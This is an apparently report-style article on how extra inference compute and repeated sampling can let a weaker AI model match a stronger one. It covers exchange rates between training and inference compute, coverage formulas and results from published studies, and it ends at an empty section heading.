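# Substituting inference compute and more copies for a better AI model

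## What inference compute is and what it can buy

Inference compute is the computation that an artificial intelligence (AI) model uses each time it runs, whereas training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create the model. For years developers improved their systems mainly by training larger models on more data. Since 2024 they have also improved them by letting a finished model work longer on a problem or by running many copies of it at once. A company or state whose best model is weaker than a rival's can use the same methods to try to catch up. How much this helps depends on the task, the time available and how the rival uses its own computers.

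Engineers measure both training and inference compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training uses these operations to adjust the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference uses the weights to produce an answer, without changing them. Training is roughly like a student's years of study, and inference is like the hours spent in the exam. More time in the exam helps with questions the student can make progress on, but does little for the rest.

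A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, also produce tokens that the user never sees. Token counts are the usual measure of inference compute, but they are rough because a large model performs more operations per token than a small one.

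A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A state or company with plenty of chips can therefore run a model it did not train.

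### Three uses for the same chips

More inference compute can improve a model's result on a single task. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports o1's results on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per question, o1 answered 74% of the 2024 questions correctly. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Generating 1,000 answers takes roughly a thousand times the compute of generating one.

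The same compute can instead run more copies of the model, each on a different task. A thousand copies can review a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to review one, but the quality of each review stays the same.

Inference compute can also produce an answer sooner, within limits. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) separates total tokens, which measure the compute used, from sequential tokens, which a model must produce one after another because each depends on those before it. Ten simultaneous attempts of 20,000 tokens each use 200,000 total tokens but only 20,000 sequential ones, so they take about as long as one attempt. The sequential count sets the minimum latency, the time from posing a task to having a usable answer. Extra copies shorten the wait only where the work divides into parts that can run side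 by side, or where the user starts many attempts and stops as soon as the quickest few have finished. Generating tokens faster reduces the time a sequence takes, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this lets a model do more reasoning in the same time.

All three uses draw on the same stock of chips. Suppose the stock can produce a billion tokens a day and one attempt at a task takes 100,000. Its owner can attempt 10,000 tasks once each, or 100 tasks a hundred times each. Running a hundred attempts at one task side by side, to get the answer within the hour, uses a hundred copies that could have been doing other work. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the day a developer finishes training a new model. The chips that trained it can then run many copies, millions by one estimate. If the model needs a hundred times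 more inference compute per task to perform at its best, it can serve only 1% as many tasks. Ord adds that one could equally think of such a system as a hundred times slower.

Unlike training compute, inference compute can be directed at particular tasks. Ord's example is a user who spends a thousand times the normal amount on a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. A tenfold larger model costs more to run on every request, including easy ones. Someone with a weaker model can therefore concentrate a large budget on the few tasks that matter most. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, considers a scale-up of 100,000 times on a small fraction of tasks. It identifies plateaus as the main obstacle, since many techniques reach a point beyond which more compute adds nothing. These plateaus were already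 shifting when the essay appeared, as OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

### Ways of spending compute on one task

A user who has decided to spend more on a single task can do so in four main ways:

- In a longer run, one copy writes more tokens or takes more steps before it answers, so that later work can build on earlier work.
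- In best-of-n, the model makes n independent attempts and a checker, such as a set of software tests or a scoring model, picks the one to keep.
- In majority voting, the model also makes many independent attempts, and the most common answer wins.
- In a team, several agents work on the same task and share what they find or divide the work among themselves.

Researchers call running a model for longer "serial scaling" and running several attempts at once "parallel scaling". Teams of copies combine the two, since their members work at the same time but build on one another's results.

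Experiments on repeated attempts commonly measure single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks a model solves in one try, and coverage, or pass@k, which is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. High coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, and a checker may accept a wrong answer (a false positive). The score can also depend on how attempts are selected. OpenAI announced that it had tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the 50 using tests and a scoring function, and would have averaged 156 with 50 chosen at random. When OpenAI instead submitted 10,000 programs per problem and left the selection to the contest's grader, the model scored 362, above the threshold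 for a gold medal.

None of the four ways is always best. Agarwal and colleagues generated more than thirty billion tokens with eight open-weight models and found no method that was best throughout. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but past a certain point, starting another independent session improved results more per token than extending the current one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least where the model works in an environment that keeps its state from step to step, such as a software project.

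### A short history

Using extra inference compute to get better results is older than language models. The lecture slides of Stanford CS224R (2026) trace the practice to the poker and Go programs of 2017, which searched through possible continuations before each move. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, called its neural network thousands of times per search and played far better than the network did alone. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect in the board game Hex, where ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search compute during play. Mass sampling came to language models in 2022 with AlphaCode, a system for solving programming-contest problems described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). It wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed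 the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the problems in the validation set this way. Majority voting raised the mathematics model Minerva's score on a standard test from 33.6% to 50.3%, though the gain levelled off before 100 samples. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and whose accuracy rose steadily with the compute used per question. By 2026 the practice had extended from sampling single answers to running agents for hours. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 agents twelve hours on each of twelve tasks, which ranged from writing fast chip code to formalising mathematics. On ten of the tasks, ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone.

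### The leader and the follower

In this report, the leader is whoever has the best model, and the follower is whoever has a second-best model but may have more compute. On which tasks can the follower match the leader, how many times the leader's compute would it need, and how long would it take?

Some tasks may need a better model, however much inference compute is available. Ord expects inference compute to help most on tasks that have objectively verifiable solutions, require methodical reasoning and take people a long time. McFadyen and colleagues found that gains differed between benchmarks in roughly this way. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16,000 to ten million added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions.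 These figures come from one fairly simple set-up, and another might gain more from the extra tokens.

Under a time limit, a follower with a hundred times the leader's chips can run a hundred times as many attempts, but it cannot make one chain of dependent steps a hundred times longer.

The multiple is meaningful only relative to how much inference compute the leader uses, because the leader can buy more too. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with its older model GPT-4o leaves this amount out. On AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3% with a single attempt and 13.4% with a vote over 64, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt. Voting therefore left GPT-4o far behind o1, but the figures don't give the difference between the two models at equal compute. A single attempt by o1 already includes a long stretch of reasoning, and OpenAI ran it at its highest compute setting without saying how many tokens it used.

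A little algebra makes the dependence on the leader's spending exact. On many tasks the score rises, over some range, by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows tenfold. Write the follower's score as a_F + b_F log₁₀ C_F and the leader's as a_L + b_L log₁₀ C_L, where C is the compute each side spends on the task, a is its score at one unit of compute and b is its gain per tenfold increase. The two scores are equal when

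log₁₀ C_F = (a_L − a_F)/b_F + (b_L/b_F) log₁₀ C_L.

If two models gain equally from extra compute, the weaker one needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's compute to match its score. If the stronger model leads by 10 points at equal compute and both gain 5 points per tenfold increase, that multiple is 100, however much compute the stronger model uses. If the stronger model gains 10 points per tenfold increase and the weaker one gains 5, the weaker model needs a hundredfold increase to match each tenfold increase by the stronger one, which soon becomes unaffordable. If the stronger model's score has stopped rising, the weaker model needs only enough compute to reach that score, provided its own score doesn't level off first.

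Li and colleagues found that larger AlphaCode models' solve rates rose faster with more samples, so a better model could reach a given solve rate with exponentially fewer samples. The two largest models differed little, however. With 1,000 samples per problem, the 9-billion and 41-billion-parameter models both solved 16.9% of the validation problems, and with a million samples they solved 30.1% and 31.8%. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern across model generations released between 2025 and 2026. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off while later ones generally kept improving, though that sample had only 12 problems. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range of compute, since a single small budget can conceal much of the newer model's advantage.

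Wang and colleagues compared teams built from Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, with agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so repeating it added little, while the best score among the Qwen teams kept rising as more teams ran. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. All eight tasks were scored automatically, which helps a weaker model that relies on many attempts. Both sides had the same dollar budget, with Qwen priced by the chip time it used and GPT-5.6-sol by the token. A price per token includes any margin the seller adds, so the two sides may have used quite different amounts of compute.

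## How much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute

A model trained with less compute can match the score of one trained with more by using more compute on each task. Researchers describe this trade-off with a curve of equal capability, which joins all the combinations of training compute (horizontal axis) and inference compute per task (vertical axis) that give the same score. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along an axis represent equal multiples of compute.

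The exchange rate is how many orders of magnitude more inference compute make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. At a rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to get the same score. At 1.5 it needs about 32 times as much, and at 2 it needs 100 times as much. If the score rises by α points for each tenfold increase in training compute and β points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, the rate is α/β.

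The curve has a steady slope only in the middle. It becomes vertical at the left end, because a model with too little training levels off below the target score however long it runs. It becomes flat at the right end, because every answer takes a minimum amount of computation, however much the model is trained. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that producing a new token takes at least about one operation. The curve therefore looks like an L with a sloping corner, and one kind of compute can replace the other only in that corner. Epoch AI estimates the rate there at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and finds that the corner often spans a few orders of magnitude.

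### Early estimates

Board games make this unusually easy to measure cleanly, because an experimenter can vary training and inference compute at will. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, and Jones rated the snapshots by the results. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search trees from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each snapshot's rating rose with the size of its tree and then levelled off.

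Exchanging ten times the training for about fifteen times the search gives a rate of 1.18. This rate held across the range of playing strengths, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected a unit of compute to be worth much less during play than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all positions. However, the player has to repeat the search at every move.

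Hex has exact rules, and the networks were tiny by the standards of language models: all the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time in total, spread over many runs in parallel. For larger systems the evidence in 2023 was more scattered. Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, with the co-author Atkinson, collected it for five techniques. For each they looked for the "span of efficient exchange", the stretch of the curve on which the marginal rate stays better than six to one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest spans they found, in orders of magnitude:

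| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

When repeated attempts are hard to check, about 28 times more inference compute replaces ten times the training compute. When they are easy to check, a million times more inference replaces a thousand times the training. The second rate is worse, at 2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training instead of 1.45. Easy checking helps mainly by extending the range over which inference can replace training. Tree search is instead limited by its range, which shrinks to nothing as the program approaches perfect play and has little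 left to gain.

The table has no figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In 2023 users could mostly only turn it on or off, so Villalobos and Atkinson could not trace a curve. Reasoning models have since made its length adjustable. For the techniques they could measure, their rule of thumb was that each saves about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other. Unless checking answers takes little compute, they expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with one another. Pruning a model and training a smaller one on more data, for example, both reduce the number of parameters.

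Ord turned these results into a formula, which appears in the Forethought version of the essay on inference scaling:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. By this formula, a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. Replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training compute takes 27 times the inference compute, or 1.43 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of pre-training. The formula's coefficient is not based on a new measurement. It lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord drew from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson; Jones's result alone would give 0.85.

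In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is close to 27. But of the techniques in the table, only repeated attempts at tasks whose answers are easy to check can span four orders of magnitude of inference compute alone. For other tasks, the example requires several techniques that work well together.

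### Language models at equal total compute

A larger language model takes more compute both to train and to run, so a fair comparison has to count both. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this when it compared Google's PaLM 2-S* model with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. Both were tested on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. The larger model gave a single answer to each problem. The smaller model used extra compute either to revise its own answers repeatedly or to search through possible solution steps, guided by a second model that scored each step.

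Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating a token takes about 2N. Multiplying the parameters by M therefore multiplies both costs by M. An owner who keeps the smaller model can put the difference into inference, and for the same total can generate

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens per problem. Here R is the number of tokens the model would generate over its lifetime with one answer per problem, divided by the number in its training data. Snell and colleagues considered three values of R. With M = 14, the smaller model can generate about 258 times as many tokens per problem when R is 0.16, 63 times as many when R is 0.79, and 16 times as many when R is 22. A lightly used model gets more per problem because its owner spreads the saved training compute over fewer problems.

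The researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The smaller model generally did better on levels 1 to 3 and sometimes on level 4, but the larger one was usually the better use of compute on levels 4 and 5. Heavy use also favoured the larger model, and at R = 22 the smaller one kept its advantage only on the easier problems. Extra inference helped very little on the hardest problems, as expected on the vertical part of the curve.

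These results can be put on the same scale as Jones's. Each token from the larger model takes 14 times as much compute, so with R at 0.16 the smaller model used about 18 times as much inference compute per problem as the larger one. It therefore used 1.26 orders of magnitude more inference compute in place of 1.15 orders of magnitude more training compute. Wherever the smaller model won under those conditions, replacing each order of magnitude of training compute took less than about 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute. With R at 22, the smaller model used only 1.13 times the larger model's inference compute. On the easy problems where it still won, that small increase was enough to make up for the larger model's additional training.

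Some features of the experiment favoured the smaller model. The larger model got no extra inference compute, though it might also have gained from revising its answers. The researchers decided how the smaller model would use its compute by sorting the questions by difficulty, which relied on knowing the correct answers, and they did not count the compute used for the 2,048 attempts. They had also fine-tuned the smaller model to revise its answers, because ordinary models at the time did this badly.

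The experiment also showed how much the rate depends on the way inference compute is used. Snell and colleagues equalled or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256, by matching the method to the difficulty of each problem. A fourfold reduction lowers the curve by 0.6 orders of magnitude without any change in training.

### The 2026 analysis of published benchmark runs

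In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same trade-off in recent reasoning models. The work was part of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a limit would achieve little if users could make up for any amount of missing training compute with inference compute.

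Ruiloba Portilla analyzed existing data and ran no models. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and the training compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates. Four benchmarks had enough data for the main comparisons: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band, separately for models with different amounts of training compute. This gave a set of curves showing how scores changed with the number of tokens. At any number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher.

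The reported exchange rate is based on where two of these curves cross a score of 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, which is 1.16 orders. The corrected figure is close to Jones's 1.18 and still fits the estimate of one to two orders that Ruiloba Portilla takes from Villalobos and Atkinson. On the long-document test, models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

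All these figures count tokens, but a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers had sized both groups of models to get the most from a fixed amount of training compute, parameters would grow roughly with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the compute, and the exchange rate would be 0.66. Developers often choose sizes differently. For example, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in the parameters they use per token. With that 1.4-fold difference, the exchange rate in compute would be about 1.

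The comparison also mixes models of different ages and designs. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that reaches 70% may well be a recent one that its developer taught to reason at length, while one trained with 10²⁵ may be an older model that answers almost immediately. Better training methods would then explain part of the apparent exchange between training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse, the training figures for most closed models are rough estimates, and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with filtering, the technique with the longest span in the 2023 table.

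When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their scores peaked at a higher number of tokens. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not score highest.

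This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it seems, because each curve combines results from different models. A mediocre model that writes at great length lowers the average at the high end, even if a better model would have kept improving there. On a test such as AIME, scores also have to level off as they approach 100%. Studies that follow one model over a range of budgets test for a plateau more directly. McFadyen and colleagues saw plateaus on FrontierMath mainly in the oldest models.

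An exchange rate goes out of date as the curves move upward. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Pre-training quality was held constant, so the gains came from later training, longer reasoning or both. The estimate does not separate the two.

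#### Two models from the same release

The two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison, since OpenAI released them on the same day. For each token, the smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how many tokens it writes. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget on all the benchmarks.

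Each model's gain from extra tokens varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks, with some exceptions, probably because the smaller model could already do the easier tasks.

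A ratio of 5.15 makes substitution impractical. For every tenfold increase in the larger model's tokens, the smaller model would need an increase of more than 100,000 times to match the gain, and its score would probably level off long before that. The ratio is imprecise because Ruiloba Portilla calculated each model's gain from only two points, low and high effort. A few percentage points of noise in the smaller model's scores could change the ratio a lot.

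The gpt-oss figures suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on harder and longer tasks. On those tasks, the model with more training gains most from each extra token, so its lead grows as both models think for longer. Snell and colleagues likewise found that extra inference helped the smaller model least on the hardest problems. Ruiloba Portilla, however, writes when discussing what the results mean for policy that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks.

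### Training smaller models for longer

A developer can choose how to balance a model's training and inference compute, depending on how much people will use it. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference over the model's lifetime. If the exchange rate is 1, the company can train with ten times as much compute and run the model with a tenth as much. The total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, and users notice no difference. More generally, the total is lowest when training compute equals the exchange rate multiplied by lifetime inference compute. At a rate of 1.2, training should use about 55% of the total. The two amounts should therefore be similar, unless the developer has already exhausted the known ways of trading one for the other.

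Developers often shift compute from inference to training by training a smaller model on more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A model trained beyond that ratio, called an overtrained model, takes more training compute to reach a given quality but less compute to generate each token. Meta's Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Google's Gemma 2-9B on nearly 900. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size has halved about every 15 months.

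Planning to make many attempts at each task strengthens the case for a small model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out the best model size when the developer knows the inference budget in advance. Training takes 6ND operations, as before, and k attempts take 2Nk operations for each token of answer length. With a fixed inference budget, halving the parameters doubles the number of attempts. The smaller model is less likely to succeed on any one attempt, so the best size depends on whether the extra attempts make up for this.

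The researchers fitted two statistical models to results from 106 small language models. Under both, the best choice was a far smaller model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also compared models directly at equal training and inference budgets, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, solved 49.9% of the questions, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, solved 27.3%. According to the compute formulas, the smaller model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts per question, compared with two for the larger model. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. They also did better after further fine-tuning, which the researchers tested on three of those tasks.

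All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not hold for the largest models. It also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt.

Overtraining has two opposing effects on how much inference compute can replace training compute. A small overtrained model can generate many more tokens with the same inference compute, which gives it more room to make up for weaker single attempts. But some of its training compute went toward reducing the compute needed to run it, so it does worse on a single attempt than a model trained with the same compute under the Chinchilla rule. Two models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore lie on different curves, and an exchange rate calculated from training compute alone, such as the one for GPQA-Diamond, combines differences in model size with differences in training.

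Using a small model can also narrow the range over which inference compute can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because the common tasks take up its capacity.

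## Many attempts with a reliable checker

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that inference compute could replace the most training compute when a model made repeated attempts at tasks whose answers were easy to check. Some checkers are almost always right. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a secret string (the flag) on a computer system, and a contestant who submits the right string has almost certainly broken in. A weak model can fail thousands of times on tasks like these and still succeed, because the checker discards the failures.

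Repeated sampling is best-of-n with a reliable checker. Each copy of the model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the copies write different answers to the same task, and the operator keeps one that passes the check.

### The odds on one task

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

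coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Solving for k gives the number of attempts a model needs to reach a chance of success c:

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

Suppose the leader's model solves a task 60% of the time and the follower's model solves it 2% of the time. The follower needs 46 attempts to match a single attempt by the leader (ln 0.4 / ln 0.98 = 45.4, rounded up).

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 60% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
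|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 2% | 46 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 916 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,163 | 29,956 |
| 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, a 60% chance of at least one success takes about 0.92/p attempts, so a model that succeeds a tenth as often needs ten times as many. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so its true success rate is rarely zero, but a rate of one in a trillion is no more useful than zero. An operator who sees only failures can't tell whether the rate is zero or just very small. After n failures in a row (for n above about 20), the operator can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly 3/n.

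If the leader retries too, the follower needs a fixed multiple of the leader's attempts to match its chance of success, whatever the target. That multiple is ln(1 − p_L)/ln(1 − p_F), where p_L and p_F are the leader's and follower's success rates per attempt. Here it is about 45. The leader reaches 97% after four attempts, and the follower after 182. Beyond that, the leader has little room to improve on this task, so a follower with enough compute reaches about the same success rate.

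An operator can save compute by running the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success, but the answer would take longer. With a limit of 46 attempts, the follower would use about 30 on average.

### The first large study of coverage

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of programming and mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Its best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub. The model edits a program's code, and a suite of tests checks the result. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

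In the same agent software, five attempts per task were enough for DeepSeek's model to outperform a single attempt by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o alone. It solved 29.6% of the tasks for a total of $10.80, compared with 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for $39 with GPT-4o.

Newer models have long since passed the 43% record, so these figures show how the method works but don't measure how far behind a follower is today. The experiment also had tests ready for every task, but a developer facing a new bug often has to write the test first.

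Coverage rose for almost every model the researchers tried. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though MATH grades only the final answer, so some successes may be lucky guesses. The exceptions were the eight Pythia models on CodeContests, which solved no problems in 10,000 attempts, putting their success rate on any one problem below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

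Within a family of models, the coverage curves had nearly the same shape when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic axis, and differed mainly by a horizontal shift. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly fixed multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. With the same total number of operations, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on two sets of mathematics word problems and on formal proofs in Lean, but on CodeContests the larger model was almost always the better use of compute.

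### Why benchmark scores rise smoothly

On a single task, coverage climbs from near zero to near 100% as the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold. Benchmark scores usually climb much more gradually, because a benchmark mixes tasks with very different success rates. For example, if a benchmark has four equal groups of tasks, on which a model succeeds 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time, its coverage is 19% with ten attempts, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points because it makes the model likely to solve tasks in one more group.

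Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained when this power law appears in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using the Pythia results on MATH from Brown and colleagues, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Across a whole benchmark, the unsolved share falls more slowly, as a power law k^(−b). They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero. A small b means that many tasks are nearly impossible for the model, and these largely determine the average failure rate once the model has solved the rest.

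Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached a similar curve by assuming that failure rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large k this gives

coverage ≈ A(1 − c·k^(−β)),

where A is the share of tasks the model can solve at all, β describes how many hard tasks there are, and c is a constant. For three small models on MATH, β came out at about 0.35. At that value ten times as many attempts leave 45% of the previously unsolved (but solvable) tasks unsolved, and cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about 700 times as many. Levi assumes a perfect checker. A different model, in which later attempts become less and less independent of earlier ones, fitted the same data well, so the shape of a curve does not by itself reveal its cause.

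A follower can use this to decide whether more attempts are worth running. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the spread of success rates from a modest number of attempts and used it to predict coverage at much larger numbers. On artificial data with a known answer, their method took two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute than extending the coverage curve directly. The method works only if success rates near zero, which a small sample can't measure, follow the same pattern as the rest.

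### Eight tries with a smaller model

Counting attempts can mislead, because several attempts may take little more time and energy than one. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) measured both directly in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*. They compared two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, giving the 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts and the 32-billion-parameter model one. They used tests that came with each benchmark to choose one of the eight programs, then graded it with separate hidden tests.

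| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt | 7B speed advantage | 7B energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

If the answers are equally long, eight attempts by the smaller model take about 1.75 times as many operations as one by the larger. The eight attempts still finished sooner and used less energy. To produce each token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, and when it generates only one answer, most of its time goes to reading them. When it generates eight answers together, each read of the weights serves all eight.

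This saving depends on idle capacity. Galanti and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia H100 chip can generate roughly 295 answers at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, and other users' requests count towards that number. Extra attempts therefore cost almost nothing for a person with a chip to themselves, but nearly full price for a follower who already keeps a large data centre busy.

Compressing a model had a similar effect to choosing a smaller one. The researchers compared Qwen3.6-27B with a version that stores each weight in about one bit instead of 16. Compression lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points, but two to four attempts made up for the loss. The share of tasks with at least one correct program in 50 attempts changed by at most 1.5 points. On HumanEval+, an older set of short programming tasks, the uncompressed model solved 89% in one attempt and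 98% within 50, so further sampling can add little.

The gap between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the larger model led by 8.7 points with one attempt each but by only 1.4 with 50, so most of its advantage was in solving tasks more reliably. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest problems, it still led by 5.7 points with 50 attempts. After 500 attempts, 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks still had no correct program.

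### Programs with machine-checked proofs

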